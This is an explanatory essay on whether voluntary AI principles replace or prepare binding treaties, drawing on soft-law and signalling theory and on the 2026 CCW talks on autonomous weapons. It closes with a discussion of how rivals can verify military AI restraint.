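# Voluntary AI principles as a substitute for binding agreements

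## Voluntary principles, binding agreements and how one can replace the other

Voluntary AI principles are published statements of how a government or company will develop or use AI. They create no legal duty, and the government or company that issued them can withdraw them. Defence ministries and AI companies have written such principles, and groups of governments have endorsed others at summits. A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Within one country, the nearest counterpart is a statute. In some fields, a voluntary text later developed into a treaty. In others, governments offered a voluntary text instead of a treaty, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the text prevented a treaty or whether there would have been no treaty anyway.

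In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus, met in Geneva to settle whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. These are roughly weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the definition. Most of the parties wanted talks on a legally binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), and the chair proposed two years for negotiating one. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. It argued that international law already provides a framework for warfare, which the Red Cross disputes. The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*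 (Løvold, 2026) reported that its legal status remained open.

A hopeful observer could see the American offer as the most that reluctant military powers would accept for now, and expect the guidelines to become binding later. That would be *enabling*, in which voluntary principles raise the chance of a binding agreement, for example by providing its text, building support or creating some trust. A suspicious observer would expect five years of talks to use up the time and attention that a treaty needs and leave every state without binding obligations. That would be *substitution*, in which voluntary principles lower the chance that states negotiate a binding agreement, or a government offers them in its place. Either can happen without the other, since a government may offer guidelines in place of a treaty and still fail to stop the treaty.

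### What makes law soft

Scholars of international law discuss this choice using the term soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts a definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal that has three dimensions. *Obligation* is whether a rule legally binds those who accept it. *Precision* is how narrowly its wording defines compliance. *Delegation* is whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law is high on all three, and world trade law comes closest to this. An arrangement that is weak on any of them is soft law.

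The instruments that matter for AI fall in rather different places:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry's AI ethics code | None towards other states, though the ministry can discipline its own staff | Usually low | None outside the ministry |
| A summit declaration on military AI | None | Low, because many governments must accept the wording | None |
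| An AI company's safety framework (its policy on the tests and safeguards its most capable models must pass) | None, unless a statute or contract takes it up | Can be high, with named tests and thresholds | Little, because the company mostly judges itself |
| A CCW protocol | Full, for the states that join | Varies from article to article | Weak, because the CCW has no court or inspectorate |

A company framework can therefore be more precise than a treaty, and a treaty protocol can be soft in two of the three columns. A binding ban may constrain less than a precise non-binding promise if each party can decide which weapons the ban covers.

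Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, regard this broad definition as a minority view and reserve the term "soft law" for non-binding rules and promises that shape what states expect of one another. Shaffer and Pollack think the right definition depends on whether one is interpreting a text or negotiating it. A judge has to decide whether an existing text binds or not, while negotiators can still adjust all three dimensions. A government that offers principles instead of a protocol is making the negotiators' kind of choice.

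The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, shows that an agreement can be precise without being legally binding. President Carter signed it with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not ratify the treaty either. After that the treaty carried no legal obligation, but Reagan announced that the United States would keep to its terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed them for several years. Guzman and Meyer are unsure whether to call this soft law or plain politics.

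### Why states choose it

Guzman and Meyer observe that General Motors would be unlikely to sign an unenforceable contract with its main suppliers, yet states regularly conclude important agreements that are unenforceable. Treaties make breaking a promise more damaging for the state that breaks it, can give domestic courts and campaigners a basis for holding governments to their commitments, and make monitoring easier. Given these advantages, it is not obvious why a government that wants cooperation would do without a treaty.

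Governments choose soft law partly because it is quicker to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and leaves them room to learn, as Shaffer and Pollack report in their survey of the literature. Companies and officials can also use it directly, whereas only states join treaties. Abbott and Snidal expect soft law where there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult or the subject is politically charged. Military AI plausibly meets all of these conditions, so the use of soft law there is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

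The ratification argument is weaker than it sounds. Authoritarian governments face no independent legislature, and in Westminster systems the executive controls parliament. Even an American president has three routes to a binding agreement: a two-thirds vote of the Senate, simple majorities in both houses of Congress, or an executive agreement that needs no vote. The last two would probably be hard to use politically for a major arms treaty. Guzman and Meyer conclude that scholars have relied too heavily on domestic obstacles. They also reject the idea that states prefer soft law because they dislike risk, since a promise that is easy for one state to leave is also easy for its rivals to leave.

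Their own explanation starts with what happens after a breach. In a commercial case, damages move money from one firm to another. Between states, the usual punishments are retaliation and a loss of reputation, which make someone worse off without making anyone better off. Breaching a treaty brings heavier punishment than breaching a declaration, so a treaty deters more breaches, but each breach that still occurs does the parties more total harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach does 10 units of net harm. Under a declaration, the chance of a breach is 30% and the punishment adds 1 unit of harm, so the expected joint loss is 0.3 × 11 = 3.3. Under a treaty, the chance falls to 20% but the punishment adds 8 units, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, which makes the declaration slightly better. If a breach did 100 units of harm, the expected losses would be 30.3 under the declaration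 and 21.6 under the treaty, which would make the treaty much better.

This argument for soft law is therefore good where breaches do modest damage but poor for weapons that might start or widen a war, unless a treaty would deter hardly anyone. That exception may matter for AI, because an inspector looking at a drone cannot easily tell whether its software leaves the decision to attack to a person.

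Guzman and Meyer offer another explanation for soft law, based on uncertainty. A state may break a rule to exploit partners who still obey it. It may also break a rule that has stopped making sense, hoping that others will follow and the rule will change. Soft law reduces the consequences of either kind of breach for the state that commits it. It is worth having when the expected gain from updating bad rules exceeds the expected loss from exploitation and from self-serving attempts to rewrite the rules. This reasoning clearly applies to AI, where a definition can go out of date within a few years. Soft law also benefits whichever state is best placed to move first and pull the rule towards its own practice.

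They also remark, as does the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, that a state that agrees to leave a text non-binding should be able to get more demanding content in return. Outsiders can check whether this happened. If a declaration is vague as well as non-binding, the states that wanted a treaty got nothing for giving it up.

### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Much of this reasoning assumes that states know what they want to agree on. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that this leaves out half of the difficulty. Earlier theorists had mostly modelled cooperation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. For example, two powers may leave each other's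 spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. The threat works only if the "shadow of the future" is long enough, meaning that the players care about later payoffs and expect to keep meeting.

Fearon objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma contains only one way to cooperate, while there are always many ways to write a treaty. States must choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they rank the possible deals differently. Each may hold out, hoping the other gives way, and neither knows the least the other would accept. Cooperation therefore has two stages, bargaining and then enforcement, and the shadow of the future has opposite effects on them.

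A simplified version of Fearon's model, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. A state can sign an agreement today that is worth 4 a year to it. If it signs and cheats, it gains 6 once, the agreement collapses and it gets nothing afterwards. If it refuses to sign for a year, it gets nothing that year, but its rival then gives in and the agreement is worth 5 a year from then on. The state values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ is between 0 and 1.

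- Signing and complying for ever is worth 4/(1 − δ). This is at least as good as cheating when 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.
- Holding out is worth 5δ/(1 − δ). This is better than signing at once when 5δ > 4, that is, when δ > 0.8.

A state with δ = 0.5 signs and complies. A state with δ = 0.9 would be an even more reliable partner, since compliance is worth 40 to it and cheating only 6. But it doesn't sign, because holding out is worth 45. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival gives in after a year. In practice both sides may hold out, and Fearon suggests that this better explains the early Cold War arms competition than the older theory.

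Shaffer and Pollack argue that states fight harder over the terms of an enforceable treaty because those terms will affect them for longer. A soft-law agreement lowers the stakes of the bargaining but makes enforcement more doubtful. The lower stakes are a respectable reason to begin with principles when states cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. But beginning with principles also suits a state that intends to hold out on a treaty anyway, for instance because it expects a stronger position once its own weapons are in service. Such a state can take part in talks on principles for years without giving up its bargaining position on a treaty.

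### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

Writers on soft law had long described it as an alternative or a complement to hard law. As *alternatives*, states choose whichever of the two suits the job. As *complements*, the two build on each other, with a soft text leading to a treaty or filling gaps that a treaty left. The international rules on the ozone layer and on bribery of foreign officials both began with soft instruments and became hard law once European governments saw the benefit. Shaffer and Pollack added that hard and soft law can also be *antagonists*, when governments that dislike an existing rule promote another one to weaken it.

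How hard and soft law relate depends, in their account, on two conditions. The first is distributive conflict, meaning disagreement over how gains and burdens are divided. The second is whether there is what they call a regime complex, in which several institutions with no agreed ranking deal with the same issue. When there is little conflict, hard and soft law tend to complement each other, even if overlapping institutions make coordination clumsy. When conflict is sharp within a single institution, unhappy states have a motive to undermine its rules but little opportunity, since under consensus any state that benefits from the rules can block new ones. When conflict is sharp and there are several institutions, unhappy states have both motive and opportunity, and hard and soft law are likely to become antagonists. Unhappy states can also set up new institutions, so conflict tends to produce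 overlapping institutions, which in turn help sustain it.

Shaffer and Pollack turn this into five hypotheses:

1. When powerful states agree on a policy, hard and soft law work as complements.
2. When powerful states disagree, hard and soft law work against each other.
3. When powerful states agree but weaker ones object, the weaker ones look for friendlier institutions and rely particularly on soft law.
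4. When an agreement fails in practice because the people who must carry it out had no say in it, powerful states add further instruments to close the gap, and their opponents may answer with instruments of their own.
5. States counter an existing rule with hard law if they are sure of their interests and have enough support, and otherwise settle for soft law.

Autonomous weapons do not fit this scheme well. The United States and Russia are rivals, but both have resisted a binding agreement, and most of the states pressing for hard law are weaker. The third hypothesis is the closest match, and it predicts that the treaty's *supporters* would look for another institution.

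A larger gap separates the framework from the question of substitution. Shaffer and Pollack are mainly concerned with soft law that undermines hard law already in force, and their evidence comes largely from trade between the United States and the European Union. *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security* (Shaffer and Pollack 2011) extends the argument to nuclear weapons and humanitarian intervention, where it finds that soft-law pronouncements blurred long-standing rules. Those rules already existed, whereas there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. Opposing a treaty that nobody has written yet is easier than opposing one in force, because delay is enough. Applying the framework to substitution therefore extends it beyond the cases it was built on, though the extension seems reasonable.

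The line between complement and antagonist is also less clear than the labels suggest. The legal scholar Margaret de Guzman objected that much international law develops because states begin to act against the accepted reading of a rule. Shaffer and Pollack, in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, grant that the line is not clear and point to Laurence Helfer's distinction between challenges that adjust a rule and challenges that attack its underlying principle. In a reply to them, James Gathii recalled that the United States described a 2001 declaration on patents and access to medicines as merely political. A government can evidently treat one non-binding text as adequate regulation and dismiss another as not law, depending on whom the text helps.

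### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution whose members and rules favour the outcome one wants. States consider who belongs to an institution, what its voting rules are, whether it can settle disputes and which ministries send delegates. Some go further and create what Shaffer and Pollack call strategic inconsistency by writing a rule in one institution that conflicts with a rule in another, hoping to change how the second is read or applied.

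Genetically modified food is their main example. The United States held that a country may restrict imports of such food only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment. The World Trade Organization (WTO) suited the United States because the WTO's food safety agreement requires such assessments and its panels can rule on disputes. The European Union wanted room for precaution where the science was unsettled, so it took the issue to an environmental treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. It obtained a Biosafety Protocol there that allows for precaution and had 156 parties by November 2009. The United States could not stop the protocol, but it secured a clause under which the protocol changes no existing rights. Under the next clause, however, the protocol is not subordinate to other agreements. A European representative remarked that the two clauses "cancel each other out".

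Food scientists at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body, had worked on voluntary standards in some obscurity since 1963. In 1995 a new WTO agreement gave those standards legal weight, so that a country that follows them is now presumed to comply with trade law. That same year the United States forced a secret ballot on growth hormones in cattle and won by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. It then challenged the European ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO, arguing that the ban departed from the international standard. Governments took notice, and at one Codex committee the number of delegates from trade, foreign and similar ministries rose from ten in 1992 to 41 in 2001, and technical discussion gave way to bargaining.

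Shaffer and Pollack believe that the hard law softened as well. When the United States challenged the European rules on genetically modified crops, the WTO panel issued a report of more than a thousand pages in 2006 but did not decide whether such products are safe. It found only undue delay in the measures taken at European level. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that the Biosafety Protocol made the panel cautious, even though the panel held that the protocol did not apply. They admit that nobody can know what swayed its members. The change in the Codex is better documented. It also shows a practical risk for anyone who signs a voluntary text on AI thinking it harmless, since another body with legal force may adopt the wording later.

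The choice of institution matters a good deal for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, which suits states that want no treaty, so the treaty's supporters are better served by an institution that votes by majority.

### How principles can displace a treaty or prepare one

The most familiar way voluntary principles can replace a binding agreement is by relieving public pressure for one. Governments work on treaties partly because voters, legislators and campaigners ask for them. A set of principles is unlikely to satisfy committed advocates, who usually insist on binding rules, but it may well satisfy people who follow the subject less closely. The advocates would then keep campaigning with less public support.

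Voluntary principles can also divide a treaty's supporters. Those who are lukewarm, or who depend on an ally that opposes the treaty, can back a respectable non-binding text to show concern without a quarrel. Britain, Germany and France sought such a middle ground in Geneva, according to a campaigner cited by The Straits Times, when they proposed negotiating an instrument without settling whether it would be binding.

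Voluntary principles can also replace a binding agreement by setting a weak standard first. When states mainly need a common rule, whatever its content, a powerful state that moves early can make its own rule the default. Armed forces then write procedures and order equipment to fit that rule, and supporters of a stricter one have to show that it justifies changing them.

The last way voluntary principles can replace a binding agreement is by delaying it. Fearon's bargaining stage can continue as long as someone gains from holding out, and talks on principles give everyone a reason to wait for the result. The gap between the chair's two years and the American five matters because each autonomous system that enters service in the meantime adds a military, a manufacturer and perhaps an export customer with something to lose from a ban.

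Voluntary texts help prepare for treaties in more ordinary ways. They give negotiators wording that governments have already accepted, and they build habits. A military that already reviews its AI systems under its own code gives up little when a treaty requires the same review, and the officials who run the reviews may come to support the treaty. Voluntary texts can also reassure rivals, though reassurance may not lead to a binding treaty. Under the SALT II arrangement, each side could see the other keep to limits it was free to abandon, but the treaty was never ratified.

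The same feature of a voluntary text can often help states move toward binding rules and help them avoid such rules. Easy exit, for example, attracts wary states, which may grow used to the rules, but it also lets them leave once the rules become burdensome. The wording of a voluntary text is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which has to be judged by what governments do alongside it.

### Telling the two apart

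Voluntary principles displaced a treaty only if one was achievable without them. If the decisive states would have refused a treaty anyway, the principles displaced nothing, however weak they are. Counting the fields that have voluntary texts and no treaty cannot show whether the principles displaced one, because states turn to soft law where treaties are hard to get. That pattern would appear even if voluntary texts had never prevented a treaty.

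The effect of voluntary principles also depends on the kind of treaty. A CCW protocol needs the consent of the United States and Russia, so an objection from either is enough to explain its absence, with or without voluntary principles. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. That would be enough for a treaty among willing states outside the CCW, though one without the main military powers. Voluntary principles could do real damage to such a treaty by drawing away the states whose support matters most, even if the American and Russian positions stayed the same.

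Three kinds of evidence can help show whether voluntary principles replaced a treaty, since no one can observe what would have happened without them. Timing is the easiest to establish. Principles that appear just as a treaty proposal gains support are more suspect than principles that predate any proposal. But the same public alarm may have prompted both, so timing is weak evidence unless support for the treaty also falls afterwards.

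Stated reasons are more direct evidence of substitution. A government that says it refuses negotiations because its principles already deal with the problem is describing substitution. The American argument in November 2026 rested instead on existing international law, and a government could make it without having published any principles. The five-year proposal does meet the other half of the definition, since the United States offered a non-binding agreement where others had asked for a binding one. Stated reasons alone cannot show whether the offer lowered the chance of a treaty, because a government can easily give a reason that is not its real one.

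The best evidence is probably what endorsers do next. If states that sign a voluntary declaration keep voting for treaty negotiations, the declaration has not divided the coalition. If they start abstaining while similar states that never signed keep voting in favor, it probably has. The comparison is necessary because a government that was already losing interest in a treaty would be especially likely to welcome a declaration. For companies, the equivalent evidence is whether they support bills that would turn their own published commitments into law, and whether opponents of those bills cite the commitments as a reason to vote against them.

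## How a rival can tell restraint from positioning

A rival usually has to judge a pledge before it can see how endorsers behave after signing, which takes years. When a government announces that people will stay in charge of its AI weapons, a neighbouring country's defence ministry must decide whether to hold back a programme of its own. The same published text may reflect real restraint or *positioning*, which means announcing restraint for reputation, advantage or delay without intending to give up anything of value.

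A rival falls behind if it trusts a false pledge, but dismissing an honest one may prolong an arms race that neither side wanted. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects militaries and companies to cut more corners on safety if there are no credible ways to show that AI work is benign, because they will fear that others will take advantage of them.

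### When cheap talk informs

A statement is *cheap talk* if its sender faces no penalty for making or breaking it. Such a statement can still inform a rival, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the firm does not. In one version, an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and find the easy one boring, while a less able Sally would find the demanding job too stressful. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can just ask her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and the firm can hardly monitor her work, so Sally claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm learns nothing. She faces no penalty for her words in either version, but only in the second does she gain if the firm believes something false.

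Some statements about military AI resemble the first version. If two navies send uncrewed boats through the same strait, each wants the other to know which way its boats turn to avoid a collision, so an announcement is enough without further proof. A promise not to build autonomous strike weapons is closer to the second version, because a government that was secretly building them would also want its rival to believe it.

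The two sides' interests often overlap only partly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this situation in 1982, and Farrell and Rabin use a variant of their model. Suppose a state's restraint can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the state would like its rival to overestimate that restraint by 0.1. It does not want to exaggerate greatly, since a state that looks harmless invites pressure. Exact claims would not be credible, because the rival would discount them and the state would inflate them further to compensate.

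A state that wants to exaggerate its restraint can still make rough claims credibly. In the standard version of the model, every level of restraint from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the harm from an error is proportional to its square. If the state wants to seem 0.1 more restrained than it is, it can credibly choose between two statements, "fairly restrained" and "not very restrained", with the dividing line at 0.3. The rival responds to them as if the state's restraint were 0.65 or 0.15. A state at 0.2 would like to be taken for 0.3, but it prefers the honest statement because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If the state wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the rival could learn nothing from its statements.

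Vague principles are partly defensible, since a vague claim may be the most that a rival would believe. Extra detail probably does not make a pledge more credible unless it helps somebody check the pledge.

Voters, allies, arms buyers and rivals all read the same published principles. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) found that a second audience can make what a speaker tells the first more credible or less. A ministry might avoid exaggerating its restraint to a rival because doing so could alarm allies who depend on its weapons. But a ministry eager to please voters might promise restraint regardless of its plans. Investors can also help keep speakers honest. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes how a leader's bare statement can become informative when firms make expensive changes because they expect cooperation.

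### A promise that everyone would make

A pledge of restraint concerns what the sender will do, not just what it knows. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such statements. A statement is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a promise can be worth keeping if it is believed and still reveal nothing about what the speaker intends to do. In Farrell and Rabin's account of his argument, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Suppose one hunter promises to hunt the stag. If the other believes it and does the same, keeping the promise brings 9 and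 breaking it brings 8, so the promise is self-committing. But a hunter who had already decided on rabbits would make the same promise, because rabbits bring him 8 if the other hunts the stag and only 7 if the other hunts rabbits too. Aumann therefore thought the promise conveys no information. A state that intends to build autonomous weapons is in much the same position, since it too gains if its rival refrains.

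Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (1998) tested this in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* with 162 people in Barcelona, who played games of this type for small sums with changing, anonymous partners. Without messages, players made the cooperative choice 35% of the time. When one player sent a message and then chose, those who promised to cooperate did so 94% of the time, and their partners trusted them just as often. When everyone knew that the sender had to choose before writing the message, cooperation after a promise fell to about 52%, which was not significantly different from the rate without messages.

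The type of game mattered at least as much. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, senders signalled cooperation 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections. In an earlier experiment that Charness describes, Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players in a stag hunt send messages simultaneously. Players signalled cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without communication.

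The players were students playing for about ten dollars, so the results may not carry over to defence ministries, but the order of events seems worth checking in real cases. A government that publishes principles after settling its weapons programme resembles the players who chose their moves before sending their messages. A rival also usually does not know which game it is in. A sincere government most prefers mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt, while an insincere one would rather build while its rival refrains, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

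### Signals that cost something

A sender that cannot persuade with words can use a *costly signal*, an act whose consequences a sincere sender can accept but an insincere one would avoid. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that sending the signal must hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *tie their hands* by exposing themselves to a penalty if they fail to follow through, typically by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*. Leaders *sink costs* by spending money up front, for instance to mobilise troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, says that institutions can likewise commit states or serve as costly signals. A treaty can therefore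 matter in two ways, by changing what a state later finds worthwhile or by revealing what it already wanted.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two mechanisms to Fearon's pair. It classifies signals by whether the sender incurs the costs now or later and whether its later conduct affects them, which makes four combinations. *Installment costs* fall due later whatever the sender does. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover some of them by doing what it said it would. A nuclear base in an ally's territory involves sunk costs to build and installment costs to maintain. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because, if the state does go to war, the lives they save offset some of what it spent.

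The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
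| Sunk costs | At once | None | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can offset part of the cost | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative system designs |

The study looked at military AI and autonomy, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI" (AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy), and how companies release large language models. It found that some signals are costly by accident. By promoting democratic AI, for example, the government risked a breach with partners who do not share those values and exposed itself to charges of hypocrisy. The study treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released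 a similar product as an installment cost. The delay presumably lost Anthropic some early customers, but a competitor could not easily have told whether the company was showing restraint or its product was not ready.

CSET's list classes policy statements as tying hands, but a statement ties the sender's hands only if some audience notices a breach and punishes the sender for it. A defence ministry's principles might meet that condition, but publishing them does not show that they do. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs improved credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs also helped when they were low. Quek framed the mechanisms mostly around threats, so the results may not fully apply to promises of restraint.

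### A worked example

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance (an invented figure) that a state announcing restraint is sincere. The state then publishes principles. The rival's belief stays at 0.3, because publishing requires a state to give up nothing, so sincere and insincere states would both do it.

The rival then asks for inspections. Suppose that 80% of sincere states would accept and that 20% of insincere ones would, perhaps because they hope to hide what matters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the rival's belief after the state accepts:

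(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

A refusal would have lowered it to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

Whether a 0.63 chance of lasting restraint is enough for the rival to reciprocate depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If it gains 5 by reciprocating when the restraint lasts and loses 5 when it doesn't, its expected gain is 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the restraint lasts. This is positive when *p* is above 0.5, so at 0.63 the rival reciprocates.

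If the sending state will soon have a new government, with a 50% chance of reversing the policy, the chance of lasting restraint falls to 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.32. The rival then no longer reciprocates, although the present government is as sincere as before. Such reversals happen. The United States launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023, but CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that it later refused to sign the text of the third REAIM summit on responsible military AI.

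Sincerity and durability are thus separate, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. Even if the rival were certain that the present government was sincere, the chance of lasting restraint would be only 0.5, which is the break-even point. More thorough inspections would not help here, but making the policy harder to reverse or a reversal less damaging would. If advance notice cut the rival's loss from 5 to 2, the threshold would drop to 2/7, or about 0.29, and a 0.32 chance of lasting restraint would be enough. Treaties commonly require notice before a state withdraws, but voluntary principles usually do not.

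The inspection offer in this example is suggestive and no more, because some insincere states accept it. Full separation, in which every sincere state sends the signal and no insincere one does, requires the cost of the signal to satisfy

cost to a sincere sender < benefit of the rival's trust < cost to an insincere sender.

Suppose a state gains 5 from being trusted. If an inspection would make a sincere state lose 2 through inconvenience and an insincere one lose 8 through abandoned projects, only the sincere state would accept it. If the insincere state would lose only 4, both would accept, and the probability the rival assigns to sincerity would return to 0.3.

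### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

Most theory about costly signals developed around threats, where a state wants its opponent to believe it is willing to fight. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examined when such signals can reassure instead. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal must be risky enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would prefer not to send it, but not so risky that misjudging the other side would ruin a trustworthy state. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of the model's predicted effects.

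Yoder is more pessimistic and gives three reasons why reassurance is systematically harder than a show of resolve. First, power shifts. A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of its intentions. Yoder's example is the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have cooperated to avoid provoking containment. A rising state's threats, by contrast, become more believable, since it will be readier to fight as it grows. Second, most reassuring acts also hurt honest states. A country that cuts its forces or forgoes an efficient weapon is more exposed to third parties. Third, a rival may not know which issue a gesture concerns. A state that gives up an AI weapon might have peaceful aims, or it might just have little interest in the region where the weapon would be useful.

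It is also doubtful that audience costs make promises of restraint credible. Voters who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind when the leader breaks a conciliatory promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not appear. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. On balance, it seems unwise to assume that making a promise of restraint public binds a government to it.

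Patell and Guest take up an extreme version of the problem. They ask how the United States, if it alone had very powerful AI, could show that it would not use the AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. Sunk costs would not show this. Both a restrained and an aggressive America would want to avoid a preventive attack while developing the AI, but the aggressive one would gain more from its rival's trust because it could later exploit that trust. It would therefore accept any fixed cost that a restrained America would, so the condition for full separation is not met. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For instance, the United States might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, although no government has much experience with such an arrangement, and the assets might be too small to matter.

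Patell and Guest also describe the type shift problem, another form of the durability problem in the worked example. In standard models, a state's intentions are fixed. In practice, officials leave, new ones arrive, and those who stay change their minds, perhaps especially once domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help a little because it provides fresh evidence about intentions.

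A pledge about drones or targeting software does not involve gains on that scale, so costly signals should work better for it than in Patell and Guest's scenario. Even in that scenario, they see some hope, because a rival that is unsure whether the dangerous capability is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, needs much less reassurance than one that is sure of both.

### Why AI restraint is hard to verify

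In the worked example, accepting inspection is the informative act, but for AI it is also the hardest one to arrange. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's software is hard to read from outside. Even if they could establish that the drone waits for an operator's approval, an update could change that, so a clean inspection is only weak evidence of how the drone will behave a month later.

Patell and Guest, drawing on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), distinguish two things a rival would need to establish. The first is that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous capability, or would not use it. The second is that there are no other powerful systems it does not know about, which might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a whole country. Both are negative claims, which are difficult to verify for any technology. If developers have trained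 a system to refuse certain requests, anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can undo that training cheaply, so the inspected state would also have to show that nobody had altered the model since.

AI is also dual-use, meaning the same capability serves civilian and military purposes. A vision system that finds survivors after an earthquake can also find soldiers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says it may sometimes be just as important to verify that a particular drone is *not* military. It considers whether devices built into AI chips could help. If the devices only verify, a state could stop verification and break its commitment at any moment, though the arrangement might hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind. Devices that enforce rules would give stronger guarantees about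 future behaviour. Patell and Guest note that the technology may still need several years of development.

Transparency poses risks for honest states too. An inspector who can confirm that a targeting system waits for human approval may also learn how to deceive or copy it. CSET lists this tension between transparency and security among the main trade-offs of costly signalling. In the worked example, suppose that fear for their secrets leads only 30% of sincere states to accept inspection, while 20% of insincere states still accept. Acceptance then raises the rival's belief that a state is sincere to 0.09/0.23, or about 0.39, which is below the threshold. Refusal also becomes weaker evidence of bad faith, since most sincere states refuse.

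Perhaps for these reasons, governments and companies mostly check their own compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts the self-verification behind current AI commitments with the rigorous checking by several parties that military systems would need. The paper hypothesises that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If so, limits on computing power might be practical to verify. That seems more plausible for large models in data centres than for small ones that fit on a drone.

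### What outsiders can observe

Rivals rarely need to read a military's code to judge whether a promise is affecting its behaviour, because a military that uses AI at scale has to buy it, test it, train people on it and deploy it. If an army promises human approval for every strike but then orders thousands of attack drones designed to keep working after they lose their radio link, the order is better evidence than the promise. Similarly, if a ministry says it will field no autonomous system without lengthy trials, outsiders can sometimes compare the date of a contract with the date of first use.

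Analysts already do this kind of work in public, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably know more than they do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, concluded that the American military uses AI mostly for narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. It also found that these applications had greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran, but that drones still needed considerable involvement from their pilots.

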